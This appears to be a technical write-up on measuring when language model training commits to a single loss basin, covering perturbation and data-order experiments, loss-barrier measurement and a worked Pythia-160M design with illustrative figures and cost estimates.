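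Chang and colleagues then compared how the models behaved. They put each model through the same safety training in four separate runs, each with the training examples in a different order. For each of 3,212 test prompts containing harmful requests, they sampled 20 responses from every resulting model and recorded how often it failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models and corrected for sampling noise.

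| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| One pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The training data only, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating a run from its own seed thus produced models only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. Even this small advantage was inconsistent, since same-seed pairs correlated less well than different-seed pairs on harmless prompts (0.819 against 0.851). Of two further runs, one shared only its initial weights with the released model and the other shared only its data order. Sharing either one had no detectable effect.

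The study did not measure loss barriers, and neither weight distance nor disagreement can replace them. The reruns do show that hardware noise from the first step is enough to make two otherwise identical training runs quite different. Its effect after a later fork is unknown.

The same study gives an example of checking a restored run. At step 1,250, two 150M reruns from the same seed were 1.12 apart, measured relative to the length of the weight vector. One of them was 1.15 from the released run, while runs with other seeds were 1.41 away. The rebuilt setup therefore reproduced the released run about as closely as it reproduced its own run, as one would hope after resuming a checkpoint.

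### One small change to the weights

As an experimental treatment, hardware noise has two drawbacks. Nobody can set its size, and it returns at every step, so a barrier could come from an unstable state at the fork or from noise thousands of steps later. Kwok and colleagues removed this noise and replaced it with a single disturbance of known size, in what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment:

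1. Train a network to step t and copy it.
2. Add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same data augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished networks.

When they left out the perturbation, the copies finished exactly identical, which confirms that nothing else was separating them.

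They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of one randomly drawn batch, so it imitates a single extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation has no preferred direction and adds random numbers whose relative spread across layers matches that of the initial weights. They scaled both to a chosen fraction of the size of the initial weights and did not perturb biases or normalization weights.

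The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At initialization, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier by the end of training. The experiments then confined the change to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight was still enough, even though that change was well below the size of ordinary hardware noise. In this network, hardware noise from the first step should therefore also be enough to produce a barrier.

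This sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 and well within the warm-up. Halfway through training, only a very large perturbation, 10% of the size of the initial weights, still caused a barrier. The Pythia equivalent of the 0.5% point depends on whether the share of training or the number of steps matters. If it is the share, the equivalent is step 715, between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000; if it is the number of steps, the checkpoint at step 128 is close.

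Both points come before the range in which the image experiments would place Pythia's commitment step. This is expected because training becomes stable to one small disturbance earlier than it becomes stable to fresh noise at every later step. Kwok and colleagues checked this by scaling a batch perturbation to the size of one step's noise and comparing it with the procedure of Frankle and colleagues. The single perturbation gave smaller barriers, so it provides a lower bound on the barrier a new data order would produce and cannot by itself show that a run has committed.

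The direction of the change also matters, but mainly later in training. At initialization, Gaussian and batch perturbations both caused high barriers, which suggests that the network's state was responsible. The network later became more robust to Gaussian perturbations than to batch perturbations. A batch perturbation is therefore the better choice for a language model experiment meant to imitate training noise.

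Warming up over 20% of training instead of 2% made the network more stable, as did a shallower and wider design with a similar number of weights. Combining the two helped more than either alone, but still left a barrier after a perturbation at initialization. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD, in line with the earlier results on small MNIST networks. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while its appendix reports the opposite for both.

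The evidence suggests that the perturbed copies learn different functions, rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with weight matching, an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Matching can reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights, but it did not reduce them at all between the ResNet-20 copies, and it found no useful reordering in the transformers they tested. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher. A better matching algorithm might still remove some of these barriers.

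Their language model experiments concern fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a specific task. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints, on five language tasks, starting from the checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Earlier and larger perturbations again produced larger barriers. Longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports another, the final checkpoint had the largest barriers.

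OLMo-1B showed a similar effect. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The later checkpoints led to higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the MultiBERT result may reflect overfitting to the pretraining data, which would make a model more brittle when the task changes, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result is an average over only two runs.

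These findings are compatible with early commitment in pretraining, because the fine-tuned copies were trained on a new task with a new learning-rate schedule, whereas ordinary siblings continue the original training. The findings do show that stability depends on the training after the fork as well as on the state at the fork. A run could be committed to one basin regardless of the order of its original training text, yet its siblings could still reach different basins when trained on other text.

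The fine-tuning results also suggest that weight distance is a poor substitute for measuring barriers. Barriers and distances rose together in the ResNet-20 experiments but had little or no correlation in the BERT experiments.

### Why the order of the data matters

Data order affects the outcome even when both siblings train on the same examples, because each step changes the weights at which the model computes the next gradient.

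Suppose that a model with weights θ₀ takes one step of plain gradient descent on each of two batches, A and B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on A leads to θ₀ − ηg_A. At that point, the gradient on B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. After the second step, the weights are

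θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

The opposite order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Both orders add up the same two gradients, so those terms cancel in the difference:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The effect of batch order is therefore proportional to the square of the learning rate, and it combines each batch's gradient with the other batch's curvature. If the loss had no curvature, the order would make no difference.

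An invented example with a single weight x shows the size of the effect. The loss on A is ½(x − 1)², the loss on B is (3/2)x², x starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on A moves x to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to 0.07. In the opposite order, the step on B does nothing because x is already at B's minimum, and the step on A moves x to 0.1. The first result minus the second is −0.03, which matches the formula's 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 0) = −0.03.

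The formula comes from *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026). In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) tested whether the direction it predicts is visible in the weights of four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sweeney trained each model for one step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, once in each order. Sweeney then projected the difference between the two resulting models' weights onto the predicted direction and used the sign to infer which text each had trained on first. The inference was correct in 66 of 72 cases (92%, against 50% for guessing). It was correct in 14 of 18 cases for the 1B model and in every case for the 4B and 8B models.

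The approximation can fail after only a few steps. It predicts that the gap in held-out loss between the two orders will grow 64-fold when the model takes eight steps on each source instead of one. The gap grew 57-fold in a 1.5B model, but only about threefold in a 4B model.

The trace of the original order also fades. In 20 runs of the 4B model, Sweeney trained both versions further on identical batches from a third kind of text. In the 18 runs that began with a clear trace in the predicted direction, the median share remaining was 27% after four more updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. In two of the runs, the difference reversed along that direction and remained large.

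The measurement covers only the part of the models' difference that lies along the original direction. The rest could have grown while that part faded, so the fading does not mean that the models became more alike. With hardware noise, a very small initial difference can become large in total. The experiment still makes it unlikely that one swap of batches leaves a readable mark on a finished run. A formula for two small steps can't be used to predict whether thousands of swaps move a run into another basin.

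Language models also train with Adam, but the derivation assumes an optimizer without memory. When *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* applied the formula to AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, the formula correctly predicted the better order in 47% to 57% of cases, depending on the number of steps, which is close to chance.

Sweeney (2026) explains the failure in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. An optimizer with momentum adds each gradient to a running average, so each gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps. If the average has decay factor β, the gradient at step r of a K-step window has had 1 − β^(K−r+1) of its full effect by the end of the window. With β = 0.9 and K = 16, this is 81% for the first gradient and 10% for the last. Swapping two batches changes how much each has contributed by then, so the terms proportional to η no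 longer cancel.

The experiments fit this account. When Sweeney fine-tuned Pythia-1B at different learning rates, the order effect grew with roughly the square of the learning rate under plain SGD, but in direct proportion to it when the optimizer had momentum. In another test, every run started from the same saved Pythia-1B state, including Adam's running averages and step count, and used deterministic arithmetic. SGD and the optimizers with memory differed in much the same way. This test is a small version of the fork that a commitment experiment needs, but it covers only a short window and does not measure barriers.

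The momentum effect may matter less over a long horizon. When β is 0.9, a gradient has had more than 99% of its effect after 44 steps, so mostly the last few dozen batches before the comparison should contribute unequally. Sweeney limits the result to short windows and notes that independent shuffles can partly average out over many windows.

Data order has little effect on how well the finished model performs. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1B Llama model for 512 steps on 25 shuffles of each of two data mixes. The standard deviation of held-out loss across shuffles was 0.001 to 0.004 nats, and rose with the learning rate. Siblings can therefore have almost the same loss whether or not there is a barrier between them. A much larger gap would be a reason to check the setup for errors, although pretraining may have a somewhat different normal range.

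Optimizer memory can also carry a difference from one batch to the next. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) trained copies of image classifiers for a few steps on differently altered versions of the same images, then trained both copies on the same second set. The copies' predictions moved further apart during the second stage, especially with high momentum. This extra separation collapsed when the researchers reset the optimizer between the stages. Changing only the weights therefore leaves out one way that a different batch affects later training.

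### The same text or different text

A comparison between siblings isolates the effect of data order only if both have trained on the same text by the time they are compared. Image experiments usually meet this condition because they make many passes over the data. Language models trained for a single pass meet it only if the siblings train to the end of the data or the experimenter shuffles only the text used before the comparison.

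Suppose Pythia siblings start at step 28,600 and train for 2,000 steps. If each draws from its own shuffle of the remaining text, they will share less than 2% of their training examples. The experiment would then compare different samples of text as well as different orders. To isolate order, the experimenter can take the next 2,000 batches from the parent's run and shuffle only the sequences in those batches.

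Shuffling a fixed set of sequences isolates the effect of order. Drawing new text from the same mixture is closer to how two ordinary runs differ over a short stretch of training, because a new seed changes which examples come next. If the two designs give similar barriers, either will do. If new text gives higher barriers, the choice of examples matters as well as their order.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of the same initial network on separate halves of a dataset. They fixed the other sources of training noise so that both copies saw the same classes of image at the same points in training. Even when both halves contained the same share of each class, barriers appeared in every type of network except those with one hidden layer. Larger batches and lower learning rates only partly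 reduced the effect.

This experiment cannot show how much the content of the data mattered, because the copies forked at initialization. Changing one weight at that point was enough to produce a barrier in ResNet-20, so almost any difference in data might have done the same. Repeating the experiment from later forks, alongside siblings trained on the same data in different orders, would be more informative. Training siblings on different domains, such as code and law, is an even stronger treatment, but it is better suited to questions about merging specialized models than to finding a commitment step.

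### A recommended set of arms

The main experiment should give each sibling a new data order at every fork point. Three siblings, each with its own shuffle of the same sequences, provide three pairs to compare. The parent's checkpoint at the end of the horizon can serve as a fourth sibling without extra training if the resumed runs reproduce the parent well and follow its learning-rate schedule.

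The other treatments are most useful at two fork points, one where the reordered siblings end with a barrier and one where they do not. At each of these points, the full set would be:

1. An exact rerun. Train two unchanged copies on the parent's data with deterministic settings, and check that they remain identical.
2. A hardware pair. Train two unchanged copies on the parent's data with ordinary settings.
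3. A perturbed pair. Change the weights of one copy by about the size of one optimizer step, then train both deterministically on the parent's data. Repeat with a change ten times as large.
4. The reordered siblings from the main experiment.
5. A new-text pair. Give each sibling different text from the same mixture.

The exact rerun comes first because it can reveal an uncontrolled difference before the longer runs begin. It can be short, because hardware noise changed the weights after a single step in the tests by Chang and colleagues. A few hundred identical steps would therefore be good evidence that the deterministic settings work. If the training software has no deterministic option for some operation, the perturbed pair loses its main advantage, and the hardware pair can be used to measure the remaining background noise.

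All copies should start with the same optimizer state and position in the schedule. If the recipe uses dropout, the exact, hardware and perturbed copies should also share a dropout seed. The experimenter should apply the perturbation to the 32-bit weights, because rounding to 16 bits could erase a very small change. Measuring an independent pair in the same way gives the barrier height between models that never shared a state.

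An optional control tests the role of optimizer memory. One copy trains on a single different batch and then returns to the parent's data, which changes both its weights and Adam's running averages. If this produces a higher barrier than a weight perturbation of the same size and direction, the changed running averages probably contribute to the barrier.

Comparing the arms can narrow down the cause of a barrier. If the hardware pair and the reordered siblings have similar barriers at an early fork, almost any disturbance is enough to separate runs from that state. If the reordered siblings have a barrier but the hardware and perturbed pairs don't, the cause is more likely to be the larger or repeated differences from reordering. If only the new-text pair has a barrier, the run has committed with respect to data order, but the choice of upcoming text can still affect which basin it reaches.

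## How are the fork points, the training length and the barrier measurement chosen?

Even with faithful resumes and a suitable difference between siblings, a forking experiment can give the wrong commitment step. Siblings that train too briefly may not have time to develop a barrier. Siblings forked late in a Pythia run train at a lower learning rate, which could itself make the barrier smaller. The protocol below deals with both problems. Most of its parts come from earlier experiments, but nobody appears to have run all of it on a language model.

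### Where to fork

The first fork points should be far apart, because the image results leave a wide range for when Pythia might commit to a basin, from step 1,000 to about step 28,600. Forks at steps 512, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 cover that range, each about four times later than the one before. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used similar spacing in their late-branching experiments on small byte-level language models. Their runs lasted 200 bytes per parameter, and they forked after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, or between 0.5% and 62.5% of the way through.

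Bisection then narrows the range. If siblings forked at step 8,000 end with a barrier and those forked at step 32,000 do not, the experimenter forks next at step 16,000, and the result shows which half to search. Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in this range, so at most five more forks are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints with different outcomes. Bisecting all 154 checkpoints from the start would take at most eight forks, since eight halvings can separate 256 candidates. If the change falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints, the experimenter has to make new ones by continuing training from step 1,000 on the parent's data.

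Bisection relies on the barrier falling steadily as the fork moves later. Image experiments support this. The test-set barrier fell with later forks in every network that Frankle and colleagues tried. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and found that the average loss along the line also fell with later forks. The pattern is less certain in language models, where Kwok and colleagues sometimes found larger barriers after fine-tuning from later checkpoints. A loss spike in the parent could also make a committed run unstable again.

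Bisection assumes that once the barrier disappears, it stays gone at later forks. The experimenter can check this by forking well after the apparent commitment step. For 160M models, good places to fork are just after steps 61,000 and 100,000, where the weight statistics that van der Wal and colleagues tracked change state. If a barrier reappears, the experimenter should instead fork at regular intervals across the whole region and take the commitment step to be the first fork point after the last one with a barrier.

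Measurement errors also matter more in bisection than in a regular grid, because after one wrong decision the rest of the search is on the wrong side. If each of eight decisions had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 34%. Repeating the two forks on either side of the final answer with new data orders protects against such errors and takes little extra compute.

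### How long to train the siblings

Siblings are identical at the fork, so the barrier between them starts at zero and takes time to grow. Kwok and colleagues tracked it through ResNet-20 training and found that it kept growing, though not exponentially. If no barrier appears after a short period of training, the siblings may just not have moved far enough apart yet.

| Training after the fork | Advantage | Main weakness |
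|---|---|---|
| To the end of the original schedule | compares finished models, as in the original image experiments | later forks have fewer steps and a lower learning rate |
| A fixed number of tokens | every pair trains for the same length | the learning rate still depends on the fork point, and the models are unfinished |
| A fixed number of tokens, then a cooldown | every pair trains for the same length and ends at a low learning rate | barriers that need longer to develop stay hidden |

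Training to the end fits the definition of commitment best, and it is worth doing for at least one early fork if there is enough compute. For a search over many fork points, a fixed horizon with a cooldown is better, provided that the experimenter tests the horizon, for example by doubling it at the two forks that bracket the commitment step. If the barriers barely change, the horizon is probably long enough. If they are still growing, the measured commitment step is likely to be too early, because some forks that show no barrier yet would develop one later. The measured step could also be too late, since the heavily pruned VGG-16 siblings described earlier developed a barrier and later lost it.

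### Separating fork time from learning rate

Under Pythia's cosine schedule, the learning rate depends on the fork point. A fork halfway through the run has half of the steps left but only about 24% of the learning rate summed over the run. Giving every fork the same number of steps removes only part of this difference. Over 5,000 steps, siblings forked at step 2,000 train at almost the full peak rate, while the rate for siblings forked at step 100,000 falls from 29% to 25% of the peak.

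That difference in learning rate could by itself produce an apparent commitment step. In the short experiments described earlier, the effect of swapping two batches grew in proportion to the learning rate when the optimizer had momentum, and with the square of the learning rate under plain SGD. At 29% of the peak rate, the effect would be between 8% and 29% of its size at the peak. Nobody has shown that this scaling holds over thousands of steps, but because it might, a smaller barrier at step 100,000 would be weak evidence that the model's state had become more stable.

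Altıntaş and colleagues report that adding a cosine schedule made no significant difference to connectivity in preliminary tests on small networks. This is only slightly reassuring, because both networks in every pair followed the same schedule from initialization. They also found in these tests that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, can preserve connectivity, so siblings should keep the parent's clipping setting.

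A parent trained at a constant learning rate avoids the problem, because every fork then starts at the same rate. Each sibling trains at that rate for the chosen horizon and ends with a cooldown of the same length and shape. This is a normal way to train a language model. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant rate followed by a linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the final loss of a well-tuned cosine schedule almost perfectly. In a run of 20 billion tokens, a differently shaped cooldown over 5% of the steps nearly matched the cosine result.

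The late-branching experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are the closest precedent for this design. After a warm-up of 18 steps, each parent trained at a constant learning rate for 160 bytes per parameter, then cooled down over another 40 bytes per parameter. The branches kept the parent's weights and optimizer state and followed the same schedule, with no second warm-up. They trained on the remaining text in a different order, arranged so that parent and branch had trained on the same text at every point of comparison. Independent pairs also used the same batch size, learning rate and cooldown. The study measured disagreement between predictions, so it offers a training design but no barrier measurements.

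Public Pythia checkpoints allow only an approximation. Up to step 28,600 the learning rate stays above 91% of its peak, so forks in the first fifth of the run are nearly comparable, apart from those during the warm-up. Siblings can hold the parent's rate at the fork constant and then cool down. For later forks, the experimenter can test the confound by crossing the two factors:

1. Choose an early fork with a barrier, such as step 4,000, and a late one without, such as step 64,000, where the rate is 62% of its peak.
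2. Fork siblings at each step and train them at the parent's own rate.
3. Fork another set at each step and train them at the other step's rate. Change the rate gradually, in a short stretch of training before the copies separate, so that the siblings share the adjustment.
4. Give all of them the same horizon and cooldown length, and compare the four barriers.

If the late siblings stay barrier-free at the higher learning rate, the change of rate cannot explain their stability. If the barrier depends mainly on the rate, the original comparison provides little evidence about commitment. Raising the rate late in a run may disturb the model, so finding a barrier would be harder to interpret than finding none.

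### Why the average can beat both siblings

At a high learning rate, training noise keeps the weights moving around a low point of the loss instead of settling there. Two siblings may be displaced in different directions, and averaging their weights cancels part of both displacements. If the loss around them is an exact quadratic bowl with Hessian H, then for siblings with weights A and B

L((A + B)/2) − ½[L(A) + L(B)] = −⅛ (A − B)ᵀH(A − B)

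The right-hand side is never positive in a bowl, so the midpoint's loss is never higher than the siblings' average loss. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 2.80 + 2x² and the siblings are at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. Both siblings have a loss of 2.82, and the midpoint, x = 0, has a loss of 2.80.

This dip can hide a small barrier. If the landscape also had a bump that added 0.015 at the midpoint, the loss there would be 2.815, still below both siblings, and the measured barrier could be zero. After a cooldown, both siblings would lie close to the bottom, the dip would almost disappear and the bump would become visible.

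Real language models show the same pattern. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) averaged 15 checkpoints, spaced 4 billion tokens apart, from a single run of a 2-billion-parameter model. The averaged model's benchmark accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points higher than the last checkpoint's while the learning rate was constant, but only 0.1 to 0.5 points higher after it had decayed. The gain correlated with the distance between checkpoints (correlation 0.925). For Pythia-12B, averaging five checkpoints gained 0.9 points after 125 billion tokens and nothing at the end of training.

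Successive checkpoints of one run are more closely related than siblings, so these numbers do not predict the size of the dip between siblings, but they do suggest that averaging and cooling down remove much of the same noise. In one test, Curci and colleagues averaged checkpoints before the learning-rate decay, and the decayed model reached 53.9% accuracy, against 53.7% without averaging. An experimenter should measure the loss along the line between siblings both before and after the cooldown, and base the decision on the cooled models. The cooldown must be the same for every fork, because a longer one may leave models in a more sharply curved region and so change the barrier.

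### How many parents and siblings

Three siblings from one fork give three pairs, and ten siblings give 45, but all of these pairs depend on one parent. They show how much the outcome varies after that fork, but not whether another run of the same recipe would commit at the same step. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used one parent at each model size, and they warn that branches from a shared parent are not independent replications.

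The effect on the uncertainty is easy to calculate. Suppose the average barrier at one fork point varies between parents with a standard deviation of 0.04 nats, and between pairs from the same parent with a standard deviation of 0.02. However many siblings the experimenter trains from a single parent, the standard error for the recipe as a whole cannot fall below 0.04. Five parents with three pairs each bring it down to about 0.019, even though they provide only 15 pairs. (This treats the pairs as independent after allowing for the parent, which is slightly generous because each sibling belongs to two of them.)

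The uncertainty estimate should therefore reflect differences between parents. The experimenter can estimate a commitment interval for each parent and compare the intervals. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should resample whole parents, keeping each parent's siblings and fork points together. Five independent parents are a useful minimum, because the range from their earliest to their latest commitment step has about a 94% chance of containing the recipe's median commitment step. The range misses the median only if all five parents fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. With three parents, the chance of containing the median is only 75%.

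PolyPythias has enough parents for this at each of its five sizes. An extra 160M run that shares its initial weights with the original does not count as another independent parent. The original Pythia-160M is also an unusual choice of parent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept the other nine seeds in their 160M ensemble but excluded this one because its loss on recent web text was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median, or roughly 0.04 nats per token. An experimenter should apply any filter like this before measuring barriers, because dropping parents afterwards could make the recipe's results look more consistent than they are.

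Each fork still needs several siblings, because commitment means that new data orders reliably lead to the same basin. Suppose each sibling has an 80% chance of ending in the main basin. Three siblings would then all land there 51% of the time, and the fork would look committed. With ten siblings, the chance falls to 11%. Three siblings per fork are enough for the search, but more should be run at the first barrier-free fork.

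### Measuring the line between two siblings

Kwok and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues evaluated 11 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair of models, including the endpoints, and Frankle and colleagues used 30. For a smooth, parabola-shaped barrier, 11 points miss at most 1% of its height. That is enough for a first pass, followed by a finer grid for pairs close to the threshold. The midpoint alone is not enough. *BUMP* used 25 points on lines between image networks whose neurons the researchers had reordered to match. Accuracy first rose slightly, about a tenth of the way from each end in the widest networks, and then dropped towards the middle. Publishing the whole curve lets readers see such shapes and any dip that the barrier formula records as zero.

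The loss at every point on every line should be measured on the same held-out tokens, because some passages are much harder to predict than others. With fixed text, most of that variation cancels when the endpoint losses are subtracted. The main sample should come from the same mixture as the training data. A second sample, from text that the siblings trained on, would show whether the commitment step depends on the evaluation data, as it did for the ImageNet networks.

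One Pythia batch, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, is a reasonable sample size for estimating the barrier. If the difference between the midpoint loss and the average endpoint loss varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the standard error would be about 0.0006 nats. The actual standard deviation needs to be measured, and error bars should come from resampling whole documents, since neighbouring tokens are not independent. Because the barrier is estimated as the maximum of several noisy values, the estimate tends to be slightly too high when the true barrier is zero.

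**Precision.** The experimenter should save the siblings' weights in 32-bit precision, mix them in 32-bit arithmetic and preferably evaluate the mixtures in it too. Near 0.02, the 16-bit format bf16 can represent only values about 0.00012 apart. If two siblings differ by 0.0001 in such a weight, rounding leaves at most two distinct values across all 11 mixtures. To catch errors in the code, the experimenter can check that the mixtures at a = 0 and a = 1 reproduce the siblings' own losses and that mixing a model with itself gives a flat line. Pythia uses layer normalization, which computes its statistics afresh for each input. It therefore doesn't need the correction required by some image networks, whose batch normalization stores statistics that become wrong after averaging.

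Within Pythia, nats per token is the simplest unit because all the models use the same tokenizer. Comparing Pythia with other families requires nats per byte, since their tokens may cover different amounts of text.

Dividing the siblings' barrier by the barrier of an independent pair shows how much of the usual separation remains. Both pairs need the same model size, number of steps, learning rate and cooldown. A design with several parents provides independent pairs without extra training, since two models forked at the same step from different parents form one. Both barriers should be measured without first aligning the models, because alignment would make the independent pair's barrier misleadingly small. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, the barrier at 160M approached zero only after the two models had been aligned.

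A study should always report the raw barrier alongside the normalized value. An independent pair may have a barrier of several nats, because the averaged model can do as poorly as uniform guessing, which gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token with Pythia's vocabulary. A sibling barrier of 0.1 nats is less than 2% of an independent barrier of 6 nats, but it would still raise the averaged model's perplexity by more than 10%.

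### What counts as no barrier

The margin of 2 percentage points from the image experiments has no fixed equivalent in nats, because classification error depends only on the model's top prediction, while loss depends on the probability it gives the correct token. The experimenter should set a new threshold for loss before looking at the results.

The threshold has to be larger than the value measured when no barrier exists. An experimenter can estimate that value by forking a few pairs very late in the run, training them briefly, cooling them down and evaluating them as usual. Ordinary reruns give another indication. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated some of their parent runs, the new losses differed from the old by at most 0.000264 bits per byte, which is about 0.0002 nats per byte, or 0.0007 nats per token at four bytes per token. Losses may vary more with larger models or other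 software.

The threshold also has to be large enough to matter. For Pythia-160M, 0.02 nats per token is a reasonable starting point. An increase of that size raises perplexity by 2% and is about 7% of the loss gap between the 160M and 410M models, judging by the losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on recent text. Because this value is a judgment call, the experimenter should also report the commitment step at other thresholds, such as 0.01 and 0.05.

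Failing to detect a barrier is different from showing that it is small. With a 95% interval around each estimate, a simple rule gives three possible decisions:

- Siblings have a barrier if the whole interval for at least one pair lies above the threshold.
- They have no barrier if the intervals for all pairs lie below it.
- Otherwise the fork is unresolved, and needs more evaluation text or more siblings.

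One pair of siblings that end in different basins is enough to reject commitment, because it shows that data order can still change the outcome. The test therefore gets stricter as the number of siblings grows, so all fork points should use the same number during the search. Any extra siblings at the final fork are a separate check.

The estimated commitment step can also depend on whether the experiment measures loss or curvature. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* measured both along the line between siblings. For some fork points the loss was already flat but the curvature still rose between the siblings, and this rise disappeared only for later forks. Defining commitment by curvature would therefore give a later step. Measuring curvature on a few lines near the threshold would show whether the same is true of language models.

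### A worked example for Pythia-160M

The following design uses public checkpoints and would estimate the commitment step of the 160M recipe. All barrier values are illustrative.

1. Choose five of the PolyPythias 160M runs from seeds 1 to 9. Rebuild their optimizer states if the originals are unavailable, after testing that method on a model whose true state is public.
2. Fork each parent at steps 512, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000, with three siblings per fork.
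3. Give the siblings the same next 6,000 batches of the parent's text, about 12.6 billion tokens, with the sequences in a different order for each.
4. Hold the learning rate at the parent's value for 4,000 steps, then lower it linearly to zero over 2,000. Siblings forked at step 512 first complete the parent's warm-up.
5. Evaluate 11 points on each line with 1,024 held-out sequences, and use a threshold of 0.02 nats per token.
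6. Bisect, then fork again at steps 64,000 and 110,000 to check that no barrier returns.

Under this design, the parent's own later checkpoint cannot serve as a fourth sibling that needs no extra training, because it has not been through the cooldown.

Suppose that, for the first parent, each estimate has a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.003 and the largest barriers among the three pairs are as follows.

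| Order of forks | Fork step | Largest barrier, illustrative (nats per token) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.900 | barrier |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.640 | barrier |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.055 | barrier |
| 4 | 32,000 | 0.004 | no barrier |
| 5 | 16,000 | 0.009 | no barrier |
| 6 | 11,000 | 0.026 | barrier |
| 7 | 13,000 | 0.014 | no barrier |
| 8 | 12,000 | 0.019 | unresolved |
| 9 | 64,000 | 0.003 | no barrier |
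| 10 | 110,000 | 0.002 | no barrier |

The commitment step lies after step 11,000 and no later than step 13,000, or between 7.7% and 9.1% of the run. More evaluation text might settle the result at step 12,000, but the true barrier there may be very close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the interval would be 8,000 to 11,000. With 0.01, the fork at step 16,000 would become unresolved and the interval would widen to 13,000 to 32,000. The commitment step depends heavily on the threshold because the barrier falls gradually here, so the full barrier curve describes the run better than a single commitment step does.

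The learning rate stays at 98% to 99% of its peak between steps 11,000 and 13,000, so it cannot explain the different outcomes of forks at those steps. By step 64,000 it has fallen to 62% of the peak. The experimenter therefore forks another set of siblings at that step and trains them at 98% of the peak rate. If their largest barrier is 0.006, the lower rate alone does not explain why the first set of siblings forked there had no barrier.

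To test the horizon, the experimenter extends the constant-rate stage from 4,000 to 8,000 steps for the forks at steps 11,000 and 13,000. If the barrier rises from 0.026 to 0.029 at the first fork and from 0.014 to 0.016 at the second, neither decision changes, so the interval stays the same. If the second barrier rose from 0.014 to 0.030 instead, that would mean the siblings forked at step 13,000 had needed more time to separate, and the search would have to continue at later forks with the longer horizon.

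The independent pairs are runs forked from different parents. If the barrier between them is 6.0 nats for forks at step 8,000, the 0.055-nat barrier between siblings from the first parent is about 0.9% of that, though still almost three times the threshold.

The same search on the other four parents might give intervals at steps 6,000–7,000, 9,000–10,000, 11,000–12,000 and 14,000–16,000. The median of the five parents would then lie between steps 11,000 and 12,000. The range from 6,000 to 16,000 has about a 94% chance of containing the recipe's median commitment step. That range is much wider than the interval for any single parent, and training more siblings from the same five runs would not narrow it.

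## What does the experiment cost at different model sizes?

The ten-fork search in the example above trains 30 siblings from one 160M parent. Training each sibling for 6,000 steps takes 180,000 steps in total, or about 1.3 full Pythia runs. Training every sibling to the end of the original schedule would take about 24 full runs. At October 2026 rental prices, the 6,000-step version costs roughly $1,800 and the full-schedule version roughly $35,000.

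### The cost of one full run

A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. That makes six operations per weight per token. For Pythia-160M, 6 × 160 million × 300 billion is about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

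The formula is approximate, especially for small models, though for Pythia-160M two errors largely cancel. It counts the input embedding table, which holds about 24% of the model's weights, even though the model reads this table by lookup with almost no arithmetic. But it leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add 12% to 23% at this size, depending on whether the code skips the masked half.

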